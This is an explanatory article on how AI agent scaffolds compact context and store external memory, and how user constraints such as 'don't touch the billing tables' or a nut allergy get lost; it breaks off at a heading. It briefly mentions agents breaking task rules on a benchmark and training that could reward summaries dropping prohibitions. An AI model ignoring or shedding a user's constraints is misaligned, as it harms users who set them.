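# Context compaction and external memory in AI agents as sources of failure

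## How a scaffold decides what the model sees

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. The model itself only turns text into more text. A program around it, called the scaffold (also "harness" or "agent framework"), builds the text the model reads, runs the commands the model outputs, and keeps the record of what has happened so far. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming work.

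On a long task, the record outgrows what the model can read at once, or what the operator (the person or company running the agent) wants to pay for, and the scaffold has to shorten it. Context compaction replaces older history with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. External memory consists of files, notes or databases that the agent writes to and reads back later. Agents could hardly work for hours without some such method, but the model then continues without text it could previously read, and some of that text may be an instruction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent in this position can still solve the task and whether it still follows the rules it received. Answering either question requires knowing what reaches the model at each step and who decides that.

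### Tokens, context and the agent loop

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. A passage of 3,000 tokens is a little over 2,000 English words. The context, measured in tokens, is all the text the model has when it produces its next step. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the large body of data used to train the model.

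*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the context grows. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final answer, which ends the loop and returns control to the user, or a tool call, such as a request to print the file README.md. If it writes a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model, which again either answers or calls a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

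The model needs the whole history with every call because it keeps nothing between calls. Codex makes each request what Bolin calls "stateless", meaning that it contains everything the model needs and the server doesn't have to keep the previous one. OpenAI also offers a mode in which its server stores the conversation and the developer sends only the newest message, but the model still works from the text that the server puts in its prompt. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse computation from an earlier call, but only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so a cache can't supply anything that the prompt lacks.

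When the scaffold leaves a sentence out of the next request, the model no longer has it, though the sentence may still exist elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to the institute's model-testing framework, Inspect, explains that compaction changes only the model's input while the agent retains the full history. An investigator who opens the log after an accident could therefore find the user's instruction there, although the model no longer had it when it acted.

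User instructions are usually a small part of the model's context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a representative Claude Code session. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including the system prompt (the scaffold's standing instructions to the model), a file of project conventions and the agent's notes from earlier sessions. The user's request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens. The agent then reads four files, which add 6,900 tokens.

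### The context limit and the compaction threshold

Every model has a context limit, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Anthropic gives the limit for its own models as either 1 million or 200,000 tokens. Bolin notes that the limit covers the model's output as well as its input, so the history a scaffold sends must leave room for the answer.

The compaction threshold, the number of tokens at which the scaffold starts compacting, is a setting. In the Codex settings file, the context window and the threshold are on separate lines. A sample in Vaughan's unofficial guide, *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026), has a window of 128,000 tokens and automatic compaction at 100,000. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, a Claude Code user can type a command that sets the threshold to 500,000 tokens on a model that accepts a million. Developers who use the companies' programming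 interfaces can also set the threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 and a minimum of 50,000, though its cookbook for developers notes that those who run the compaction loop in their own code can go below that minimum. OpenAI uses 200,000 in its sample code.

Many operators leave the compaction threshold at its default. Inspect's default is 90% of the model's context limit. The agent framework from Docker, a software company, also compacts at 90%, but lets the operator turn automatic compaction off. Salle and colleagues put the usual range across scaffolds at 90 to 95%. Because the threshold is a percentage, an operator who swaps a 200,000-token model for a million-token one moves compaction from 180,000 tokens to 900,000 without changing the compaction setting. A scaffold can also use the wrong limit. When Inspect can't determine a model's context window, it prints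 a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, so by default it compacts at 115,200 tokens whatever the model's actual limit.

Salle and colleagues used one open-source scaffold, OpenCode, and tested every model with the same compaction thresholds, ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. That range is 16 to 38% of the window for the models with a limit of about a million tokens, and 40 to 95% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which accepts 400,000. At the lowest threshold, the two OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, these two and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.7 and 2 compactions. The context limits were the same at both settings, so the difference in frequency came from the threshold the researchers chose.

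### Reasons to compact below the limit

A scaffold may start discarding history at 160,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million, and one reason is cost. The scaffold resends the history at every step, so the model processes early tokens repeatedly, and the total processed grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Caching weakens this argument a good deal. Bolin reports that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly instead. But compaction changes text near the start of the prompt, which disrupts the cache. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that developers pay to write new text to the cache each time they clear old content, so compacting very often can reduce the savings.

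Scaffolds also compact to reduce delay, although compaction itself takes time. OpenAI advises developers to drop items older than the latest compaction because smaller requests reduce the slowest response times. But in most scaffolds, the agent has to wait for the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that compaction took 26 to 44% of total running time for two openly available models on programming and web-research tasks. The researchers compacted at several different frequencies, and they were testing a system that writes the summary in the background, so they had an interest in the problem being large. Even so, their figures suggest that compaction can add considerable delay.

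The remaining reason to compact is that responses get worse as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small for this reason, and several research groups have measured the decline on long inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic has recommended compaction thresholds as low as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. With thresholds this low, the scaffold compacts routinely, long before it has to.

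An operator who compacts late risks the model using a crowded context poorly, but compacting earlier means compacting more often, and each summary may leave something out.

### The channels by which an instruction arrives

The instruction "ask before deleting anything" is a side constraint, meaning that it limits how the agent may do the task but isn't part of the goal. It can reach the model in several ways. The operator can write it into the system prompt, or the user can type it in a message, which makes it part of a user turn. It can also come in a tool result, such as when the agent opens a file that contains the rule, or in a memory entry, which is a line in a file outside the conversation that the scaffold loads into the context.

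OpenAI's interface gives each item in the prompt a role, which affects how much weight the model should give that item. Bolin lists the roles in descending priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Codex puts its sandbox permissions, including the rules for when the agent must ask before running a command, in a developer message. It puts the user's standing instructions in a user message.

Whether an instruction survives compaction depends mostly on where the scaffold keeps the original. The table shows how three scaffolds usually treat instructions when they summarise the history.

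| Channel | Usual treatment at compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Claude Code, OpenCode and Inspect all keep it in full |
| User turn | Claude Code and OpenCode replace it with whatever the summary restates; Inspect keeps the input messages that set the task and summarises the later conversation |
| Tool result | The summary replaces it; the full text returns if the agent opens the file again |
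| Memory entry | Claude Code loads its main memory file and the project's main instruction file again from disk |

Some of these rows have exceptions that an operator could easily miss. Anthropic says that Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, comes back after compaction if it is in the project's main folder, but a copy in a subfolder stays out of the context until the agent next reads a file there. The same is true of rules that a user has restricted to certain file paths. "Skills" the agent has used, which are longer sets of instructions for particular jobs, also return, but only up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. The scaffold keeps the beginning of each file, so a prohibition near the end of a long skill can be lost while the rest remains. Claude Code also rereads up to five recently modified files after compacting, but according to Anthropic, a file of more than 5,000 tokens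 comes back only as a reference to its location.

An instruction typed into the chat, such as "don't touch the billing tables", carries the user's authority, but nothing protects it from being lost in compaction. The same instruction in the main CLAUDE.md file would return after every compaction, and Anthropic recommends moving a rule there if it has to persist. Anthropic also offers hooks, small programs that the scaffold runs at fixed moments. Compaction doesn't affect them because they run as code.

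### An invented example

The figures here are made up, to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent is migrating a company's database. Its context limit is 1 million tokens and its operator has set the compaction threshold at 160,000. Each step, meaning one tool call and its result, adds 3,000 tokens. When the total reaches the threshold, the scaffold replaces the whole message history with a summary of 5,000 tokens. To keep the sums simple, the system prompt, the tool list and the user's opening message count as zero. (With 7,850 tokens of startup material, as in Anthropic's sample session, the first compaction would come three steps sooner.)

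After 53 steps the context holds 159,000 tokens. Step 54 brings it to 162,000, which triggers compaction. The agent restarts from 5,000 tokens and needs 52 more steps to reach the threshold again, since 5,000 + 52 × 3,000 = 161,000. Over 300 steps it compacts five times, after steps 54, 106, 158, 210 and 262.

Without compaction, the 300 steps would have produced 900,000 tokens, all of which would have fit within the limit. Compaction does lower the operator's bill. Without it, the model would process about 135 million input tokens, because it reads the growing history 300 times. With it, the total is about 24 million, including the five readings needed to write the summaries. Caching would narrow the difference in cost.

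The threshold alone changes how often the agent loses its history:

| Compaction threshold (tokens) | First compaction after step | Compactions in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17 | 19 |
| 160,000 | 54 | 5 |
| 380,000 | 127 | 2 |
| 900,000 | 300 | 1 |

At step 55, under the 160,000 setting, the model can read the system prompt, the tool list and the summary, which is about 3% of the length of what it replaced. The output of the first 54 commands is gone, but the files the agent changed are still on disk and it can reopen them. Suppose the user's opening message included the words "don't touch the billing tables", and no file contains that sentence. The rule is in the model's context at step 55 only if the summariser (the model and prompt that write the summary) included it in the summary. At step 106 the summariser works from the first summary and the 52 steps since, so a rule missing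 from the first summary will also be missing from the second unless the user has repeated it.

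## Truncating, clearing and summarising the history

In the database example, the rule about the billing tables survived only if the summariser repeated it. A scaffold that dropped the oldest messages would certainly have lost the rule, while one that deleted only the output of old commands would have kept it. Developers use all three methods and often combine two of them.

### Dropping old turns

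Truncation is the simplest of the three methods. The scaffold counts back from the newest turn until it reaches a fixed number of turns or tokens, and leaves everything older out of the next request. A turn here is one round of the agent loop, consisting of the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result. Truncation needs no extra model call, so it adds no cost and almost no delay, and it leaves the remaining turns unchanged. But the older turns are lost completely, including their record of which commands the agent ran. If the scaffold treats the user's opening message like any other old message, it also drops the task.

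A scaffold can avoid that by keeping the first turns as well as the last ones and cutting the middle. An instruction such as "Don't touch the billing tables" then survives if the user wrote it in the opening message, but not if the user added it at step 40 and the agent is now at step 200. The agent also loses the history of how the files reached their current state, so it may come across its own changes with no record of having made them.

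Chen and colleagues call pruning by age brittle, because a detail that looks incidental can turn out to be necessary many steps later. That's plausible, but there is some evidence against it. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues deleted whole turns instead of summarising them and got comparable results at lower cost. Lindenbauer's group still objects that the method breaks up the agent's chain of reasoning.

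### Clearing tool output and old reasoning

Most of the text in a programming agent's context comes from its tools. In preliminary runs by Lindenbauer and colleagues, tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Tool-output clearing removes tool results from the history and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the paper's definition, turn *i* consists of reasoning *r*, an action *a* (the tool call) and an observation *o* (the result). Before step *t*, the scaffold replaces *o* with a placeholder in every turn where *i* < *t* − *M*, where *M* is the number of recent turns to leave intact. It keeps *r* and *a* in every turn. With *M* = 10, an agent about to take step 55 has the full results of steps 45 to 54. For steps 1 to 44, it has its reasoning, its tool calls and placeholders such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity."

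Clearing tool results removes a rule that the agent read from a file at step 3, but not one that the user typed into the chat, since user messages aren't tool results. The tool call that opened the file stays in the context, and the model can open the file again, but only if it infers that it needs to. Some results can't be recovered, such as an error message from a server that has since restarted. Clearing also only slows the growth of the context, because the reasoning and the tool calls keep accumulating, so on a long enough run the scaffold needs a second method as well.

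Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and scaffolds can also strip this text from earlier turns. The agent keeps a record of what it did and what happened, but loses the alternatives it rejected and the plans it hadn't yet carried out. Anthropic offers this as a setting, which by default keeps reasoning only from the latest turn. Unlike Lindenbauer's group, Anthropic starts a new turn only when the user sends a message, so all the tool calls in between belong to the same turn. An agent that works for hours on a single request is therefore still in its first turn, and the default setting clears none of its reasoning.

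### Summaries, and summaries of summaries

To summarise the history, the scaffold sends it to the summariser, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. In Anthropic's example for developers, summarising reduces a history of more than 50 exchanges from close to 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000.

An operator can predict which text truncation or clearing will remove, but what a summary leaves out depends on what the summariser selects as important. The summary can also be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues describe a programming task in which the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep the calls in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. In a web-research task, the summary left out the correct one of the agent's three candidate answers,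 and the agent never returned to it. Omissions like this accounted for roughly 90% of the failures the researchers found.

A scaffold can summarise only the older part of the history. Once 31 turns have built up, the scaffold that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested summarises the first 21 and keeps the last 10 word for word, along with the system prompt and the user's task. After another 21 turns it summarises again, this time from the first summary plus turns 22 to 42. This limits the size of the context however long the run lasts, which clearing doesn't do.

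The drawback, as in the database example, is that the second summary is partly a summary of the first, and it may drop more than the first did. If each summary had an independent 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 59% chance of surviving five summaries.

An operator can also have a smaller, cheaper model summarise the history for the model doing the work. The steps stay the same, but the weaker model selects what to keep for the stronger one.

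### Settings and defaults

An operator can choose the method, the threshold, the summariser, the summary prompt and which content to protect. The table gives the defaults for several services. The OpenCode figures come from Salle and colleagues, who built their experiments on it.

| Method | Starts at | Stays word for word | Who summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-result clearing, Anthropic | 100,000 input tokens | The 3 latest tool results, all tool calls and all messages | Nobody |
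| Compaction in the developer's own program, Anthropic | 100,000 tokens | None of the message history | The main model, unless the developer names another |
| Compaction on the server, January 2026 version, Anthropic | 150,000 input tokens | None of the message history, unless the developer puts some back | Claude |
| Compaction on the server, OpenAI | The developer's threshold | Tool definitions added during the conversation | OpenAI's server |
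| Tool-output clearing, OpenCode | Any point at which it would free 20,000 tokens | The last exchange, 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and all tool calls | Nobody |

OpenAI also applies a default threshold when a developer sets none, and it rejects any setting below 1,000 tokens, according to *Claude Code*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to different companies' models.

The default prompts vary widely in how much they cover. The one in Anthropic's January 2026 version calls for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. The much longer prompt for compaction in the developer's own program covers the user's constraints and preferences, approaches that failed, and any promises made to the user. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used in OpenCode also covers constraints that should persist. A custom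 prompt for Anthropic's server replaces the default completely. One of Anthropic's own samples directs the summariser to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copied it would have no instruction to record what the agent must not do.

Neither of these Anthropic versions has a setting for summary length, so a developer who wants a longer summary has to ask for it in the prompt.

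Developers can also protect content more directly. Anthropic lets them exempt particular tools from clearing, though none are exempt by default. The January 2026 version of server compaction has an option, off by default, that pauses the agent once the summary is ready so that the developer's program can put recent messages or instructions back. A program could use the pause to restore the billing-tables rule after each compaction. In the newer version that Anthropic now recommends, the developer's program decides when to compact and can keep the latest turns word for word.

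Checking for a missing rule is harder with OpenAI's service because developers can't read the compacted history, which the server returns in an encrypted form "not intended to be human-interpretable". Tools that the developer added during the conversation remain available if the server compacts automatically, but the developer has to supply them again after explicitly requesting compaction.

Anthropic warns that its compaction feature for developers' own programs can miscount tokens when the agent uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. In its example, the context might be only 63,000 tokens, but the feature also counts 270,000 tokens that the search tool read from the cache over several internal calls. The resulting count of 334,400 triggers compaction far too early. If a tool call is still waiting for its result when compaction begins, the feature deletes the call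 from the history, and Claude issues it again afterwards if it still seems necessary.

### The effect on task success

Simple clearing does about as well as summarising on programming tasks of moderate length. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two with a baseline that kept the full history. They used SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Each agent had up to 250 turns. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per attempt.

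| Model | Full history | Tool output cleared | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

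Most of the cost savings are large, but most differences in solve rate within a row mean little because the margins of error are three to four points either way. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, in the last row, which lost 4 points when the scaffold cleared tool output and 9 when it summarised. The paper marks both losses as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with its general conclusion that neither method significantly reduces performance.

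Summarising usually cost slightly more than clearing, partly because writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. Agents with summaries also tended to work for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with clearing and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer's group suggests that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. With Qwen3-32B, however, clearing rather than summarising lengthened the runs.

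The results depend on tuning. When the researchers tried a second scaffold, OpenHands, on 50 of the problems, clearing with 10 turns of tool output kept performed much worse than it had in SWE-agent. Clearing matched summarising only when they kept 58 turns. They suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts that SWE-agent deletes from the history, so 10 turns contain less useful material. They also tried combining the methods, clearing tool output first and summarising only after 43 further turns. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone. With the original interval of 21 turns, the combination was less cost-efficient.

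These experiments provide little evidence about very long runs. The first summary came after 31 turns and the second after 52, so a Gemini run of average length had one summary, or a second at the very end. The scaffold also kept the system prompt and the user's task in the context throughout, so, as Salle and colleagues point out, neither method could remove a rule stated in the task.

Salle's group tested longer runs, with newer models, in a scaffold that replaces the whole history. They compared five strategies in OpenCode, all with a threshold of 160,000 tokens:

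- the default, in which the model doing the task writes the summary
- the default plus tool-output clearing
- the default plus a copy of the full history saved to disk
- removal of reasoning from all but the last 10 turns before summarising
- summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model

The main comparison tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it must train a small language model. The tasks were three papers, two programs, and six training tasks, each pairing a model with a test it should be trained to do well on.

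No strategy beat the default on any benchmark by more than the margin of error. Some scored lower than the default on PaperBench, where scores run from 0 to 1. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Summaries written by Haiku also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while the change for Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error. Clearing tool outputs produced scores close to the default for all three models. The choice of strategy made no significant difference on ProgramBench, and results on PostTrainBench varied too much to tell whether it made a difference there.

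The reasoning result probably reflects worse summaries. The summary replaced everything in the context, so the old reasoning was going to be removed anyway, and removing it slightly earlier changed only what the summariser had to work from. GPT-5.4 may put things in its reasoning that it states nowhere else, and Opus 4.6 may do this less, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Opus coped with Haiku's summaries and the OpenAI models didn't. Salle and colleagues suggest that this might be because Haiku and Opus both come from Anthropic. The obvious test would be to give the OpenAI models summaries written by a smaller OpenAI model. Salle and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5-nano's summaries were about as good as GPT-5's, but that work used a search benchmark that supplies all the material at the start.

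The individual figures warrant caution. Each PaperBench score is an average over about six runs, two per task. Four alternatives, three models and three benchmarks make 36 comparisons with the default, so one or two large gaps could be chance. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission, and the PaperBench grader, a small language model, marked the code without running it. The finding that no strategy clearly beat the default is more reliable than any single drop because it rests on all 36 comparisons. It is also fairly safe to conclude that operators should retest a method before using it with a different model.

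The scores measure how well the agent did the task, and only some of them take account of whether it broke rules. The researchers excluded PostTrainBench runs flagged for breaking a rule, but they had no such check for PaperBench, so an agent that broke a rule there could still have scored well.

### Checking, timing and training the summary

Ordinary scaffolds don't check the summary before the agent starts relying on it, but Slipstream, built by Chen and colleagues, does. When the context reaches the threshold, the agent carries on with the full history while a summariser works in parallel. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 3.7 more steps in programming tasks and 2.1 in web research. A judge, which by default is the agent's own model with a separate prompt, then compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the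 agent relied on and supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary at least 7 out of 10, the scaffold adopts it and adds the new steps. Otherwise, the scaffold repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

The agent's next steps are useful evidence because the agent took them without having seen the summary. In an ordinary scaffold, an agent given a faulty summary acts in line with it, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the fault. The researchers also found that, in web research, 97% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour did so at the next step. In programming, 60% did so at the next step and 88% within three steps.

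Slipstream solved more tasks than ordinary compaction in all 12 configurations tested. The gain was between 2.6 and 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and between 1.3 and 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. Slipstream also cut running time by 11 to 40%. A version that summarised in parallel but skipped the judge's check was faster than ordinary compaction but no more accurate, so the gain in accuracy came from the judge. Even a judge with 2 or 3 billion parameters, about a quarter to a third of the agent's size, added between 4.8 and 9.8 points.

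In programming tasks the judge rejected only 5.4 to 8.5% of summaries, but even this rate could make such a difference because agents compact repeatedly during a run. The standard threshold was about a fifth of the length of an average run, so an agent would compact roughly five times. At a 7% rejection rate, and assuming rejections are independent, about 30% of runs would have at least one faulty summary.

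It's unclear how much of this gain would carry over to larger models. The agents had 9 and 36 billion parameters, and in the programming tests they compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, compared with the 160,000 that Salle and colleagues used. The judge can also miss lost side constraints, because it is given only the summary and the next few steps, not the original history. If the summary omits "don't touch the billing tables" and the agent spends those steps on the customer tables without mentioning the rule, the judge can't detect the omission.

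Other designs change when compaction happens. A fixed threshold can interrupt an agent in the middle of debugging, when much of the detail still matters. Anthropic's cookbook for developers suggests compacting at natural boundaries instead, such as after every few support tickets. Salle and colleagues mention several research systems that let the agent decide when to compact. In SelfCompact, by Li and colleagues, the model also decides how to compact. In Context-Folding, by Sun and colleagues, the agent opens a separate branch of the history for each subtask. Once the subtask is complete, the agent replaces the branch with a summary, so the main history keeps the outcome without every command that led to it.

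Developers have also begun to train models for this. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. ReSum, by Wu and colleagues, trains a separate summariser and then trains the agent to continue from its summaries. MemAgent, by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to keep a fixed-length memory while it reads a long text. Such training should improve whatever the reward measures. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, a summary that leaves out a fact the agent needs will tend to lower it, but one that leaves out a prohibition may not, and could even raise it if breaking the rule makes the task easier.

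## External memory and its own ways of failing

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the summariser can have the agent store information outside the context, in files, notes or a database. Unlike compaction, external memory doesn't have to discard anything. A rule such as "Don't touch the billing tables" can stay in a file, word for word, for as long as the file exists. But the rule has no effect until it is back in the context. The agent has to record the right information, know that the note exists, find it, and apply it at the right step.

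### Notes, transcripts, databases and paging

The simplest form of external memory is a folder of notes. Claude Platform Docs' *Memory tool* describes how Anthropic's version works. Suppose a user asks for help with a customer's ticket. The model first requests a list of the files in a directory called /memories. The developer's application, which stores the files, returns their names and sizes. The model then requests the contents of a file that looks relevant, such as customer service guidelines, and the application adds them to the context as a tool result. The model can also create, edit, rename and delete files.

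When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else, record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, and assume that its context might be reset at any moment. The instruction doesn't mention the user's constraints, so whether the agent records them depends on the model's judgement or on extra guidance from the developer.

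For software projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any startup script. Each later session should begin by reading these files and end by updating the log. The agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, because later sessions rely on the log being accurate.

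Anthropic also suggests combining memory with compaction, so that memory files keep the information that must survive summarising. This can still fail for a rule the agent seldom needs. After the agent reads the rule from a memory file, tool-output clearing can remove it from the context unless the developer exempts the memory tool. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been read for a long time, and one of those could contain a prohibition that hasn't come up yet.

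Other products supply stored information without a request from the model. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory records and inserts information automatically and has no lookup tool.

A scaffold can also save the complete transcript to a file before it compacts. Nobody has to decide what to keep, but the agent has to search a file as long as the whole history.

Larger stores are usually databases of many short records. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the usual steps for retrieving them. The system first filters the records by properties such as age or task. It then compares the remaining records with the current request using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. Finally, it ranks the closest matches and inserts the best into the prompt. Inserting too many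 records adds noise, and inserting too few can leave out something the agent needs.

Operating systems use paging to move blocks of data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied the same idea to language models. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes how the context takes the place of the fast memory and the model itself moves information into and out of it. MemGPT influenced many later designs, but it relies on the model to request the right information at the right time.

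### Where a saved rule can fail

A rule can fail at six points between the user's message and the agent's action. The table illustrates them with invented examples that continue the database migration scenario.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Never written | The agent saves its progress but not the rule about the billing tables |
| Written wrongly | The note reads "be careful with the billing tables" |
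| Not retrieved | The agent never opens the note |
| Wrong item retrieved | The agent opens the rules for the test database instead of the live one |
| Out of date | The user later extends the rule to the customer tables, but the note stays the same |
| Retrieved but ignored | The rule is in the context and the agent changes a billing table anyway |

Agents may save very little to external memory unless forced to. Saha, an independent developer testing his own memory software, had Claude Sonnet 5 add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. In five runs the agent had memory tools, and the project's instruction files contained 32 mentions of how to use them, but it saved at most one note per run.

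In another run, Saha put four relevant notes in the store beforehand, and the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the scaffold automatically inserted a list of the notes, the agent used them, and in one of the two such runs it immediately requested the full text of every note on the list. All of these runs passed their tests, but the agent had little need of the notes because they mostly covered things it could find by reading the code. A note containing a rule recorded nowhere else would matter more, but the agent would still need some sign that the note existed.

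Notes can also be wrong from the start. *Memory Tax* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers bypassed retrieval and gave the model the correct stored records directly. This reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them, and the researchers attribute the remainder to restructuring and compression when the system built the records. Mishra and Mishra found that how notes are written can matter a great deal. In their tests, a user states a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund or a diagnosed fix for a server, and the agent needs it in a later session to make the right tool call. When they replaced hand-written extraction rules with a general-purpose language model, success on IT tasks that required several facts fell from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught.

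Similar records are easy to confuse. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) built a deliberately confusing set of 40 documents, in groups of four that were nearly identical except for one value, such as the strength of a drug's effect in different trials. A search by embeddings ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. On a more ordinary collection of drug facts, a system that retrieved the five closest matches answered every question correctly, even with 10,000 facts in the store.

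A memory store can cause errors by accumulating old values. Mishra and Mishra found that when the user had revised a fact, agents using embedding search succeeded on only 35 to 70% of tasks, depending on the subject. The search returned both the old and new values without indicating which was later. Agents using a store that overwrote old values succeeded on 75 to 100% of tasks. Those using summaries succeeded on 70 to 100%, since a model that rewrites its summary after each session tends to keep the latest value. Adding embedding search to the overwriting store made results worse because the search brought back the old values.

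An agent may fail to use a correct record even when it is in the context. In 55 of the sessions with revised facts, the search returned the latest value, and the agent, GPT-4.1 mini, acted on it in 30. It ignored the value in at most the other 25 (45%), because the automatic scoring sometimes missed cases in which the agent did use the information. A manual check of 100 sessions found seven such cases. Some of the other failures probably belong under outdated records, since the agent may have acted on an old value that appeared beside the new one. But agents given a clean transcript of everything also left up to half of the facts in it unused when a task needed several at once.

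Using a stored constraint without a reminder seems to be harder than recalling it. In *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests both in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, models retrieved stored facts almost perfectly when asked, but their ability to act unprompted on a stored constraint declined sharply. A model can also apply a constraint too loosely. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the memory records that a user dislikes cooking for dates because the preparation and cleanup are overwhelming. The agent avoids suggesting a home-cooked meal but includes a relaxed cooking class among its alternatives.

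### A saved allergy and a macaron recipe

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) describes a case in which the system stores a fact correctly and can recall it, but the fact still has no effect. A user mentions a tree-nut allergy, which amounts to a rule against recommending food that contains nuts. The memory system saves the allergy, and the conversation continues for 38 more sessions on other subjects. When the user asks what they are allergic to, the system finds the record and the model answers correctly.

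The user then asks for a macaron recipe. The system searches for records that resemble the request, but the nut allergy record is too dissimilar to be retrieved. Without it, the model writes a recipe with almond flour. The model can identify the ingredients in macarons, but it never has the allergy and the recipe request in its context together. Four of the six memory systems that Li and colleagues tested failed this task.

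The weakness is that the search runs before the model. If *M* is everything in the store and *q* is the request, the search selects a subset *R*(*M*, *q*), and the model answers from *q* and that subset alone. The search therefore can't use facts that only the model has learned, such as that macarons contain almonds, when selecting the subset.

Li and colleagues built 125 tasks of this kind. The six systems recalled 76 to 100% of the stored facts when asked directly, but applied them to no more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. When the fact was already in its context, the same model, GPT-5-mini, answered 84% correctly. A simple alternative that always kept a profile of the user in the context reached 68.8%.

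The researchers selected tasks on which search was likely to fail, discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidates because the request resembled the stored fact too closely, so the scores don't measure how often such cases come up in ordinary use. Such a case could easily come up in the database migration, though. If the next step were to tidy a table called acct_ledger, a search based on that name might not return a rule about "billing tables", even though a model with both in its context would probably connect the two.

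### Saving the whole history to disk

Saving a complete transcript avoids the risk of writing down the wrong thing. Salle and colleagues tested this approach by having OpenCode write the entire history to a file just before each compaction, including the system prompt, every message and every tool result. The summary gave the file's location. With a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens, PaperBench scores stayed near the default for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context limits of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

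Making the history recoverable didn't improve the results. The drop in scores may be partly chance, since each score comes from so few runs. Reading old history may also have distracted the agent or filled its context. Salle and colleagues don't report how often the agents opened the file, so it's unclear whether they read it without benefit or never looked at it.

If an agent's history is saved when it reaches the 160,000-token compaction threshold, reading all of it back would immediately trigger another compaction. The agent has to search the file instead, so it needs to know what to search for. It will usually notice that it has forgotten a file path when it needs the path, but if it has lost the instruction "don't touch the billing tables", it may have no reason to search, because the rest of the task makes sense without that rule.

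### Repeated compaction compared with a separate store

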